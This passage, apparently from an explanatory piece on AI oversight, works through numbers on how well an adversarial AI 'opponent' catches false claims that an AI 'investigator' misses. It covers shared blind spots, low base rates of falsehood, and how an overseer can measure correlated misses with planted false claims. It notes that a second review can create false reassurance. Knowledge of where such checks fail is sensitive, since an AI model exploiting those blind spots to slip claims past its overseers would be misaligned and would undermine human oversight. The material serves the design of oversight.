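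In the last row, the opponent misses every false claim that the investigator missed but still persuades the judge to reject some true ones. The second stage then makes the result slightly worse, but also makes it look better because each surviving claim has passed two reviews. Successive judges who rely on one case file can create the same false reassurance. Partial overlap between the opponent's and investigator's blind spots is more likely than either extreme. If they share blind spots on half of the 60 claims and the opponent is as good as before on the rest, about 38 false claims survive.

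The value of an opponent also depends on how common false claims are. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were false, the investigator would miss six. The opponent would catch about four of those six but would also defeat 56 true claims, or about thirteen for each false one caught. An overseer with a very reliable investigator might therefore use the opponent only for claims where a mistake would be serious. She could also let a second system argue for claims the investigator has rejected, since nobody else argues for them in this arrangement.

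An overseer can test how often the two systems miss the same falsehoods before relying on them. She plants 200 claims that she knows to be false, has each system review all of them separately, and counts those that both miss. With the error rates in this example, a count of about 17 would suggest that their mistakes are independent, while one near 60 would mean that the opponent adds almost nothing. The test can include only falsehoods that somebody has already recognised, so it will not reveal the kinds that the overseer and both systems all fail to notice.
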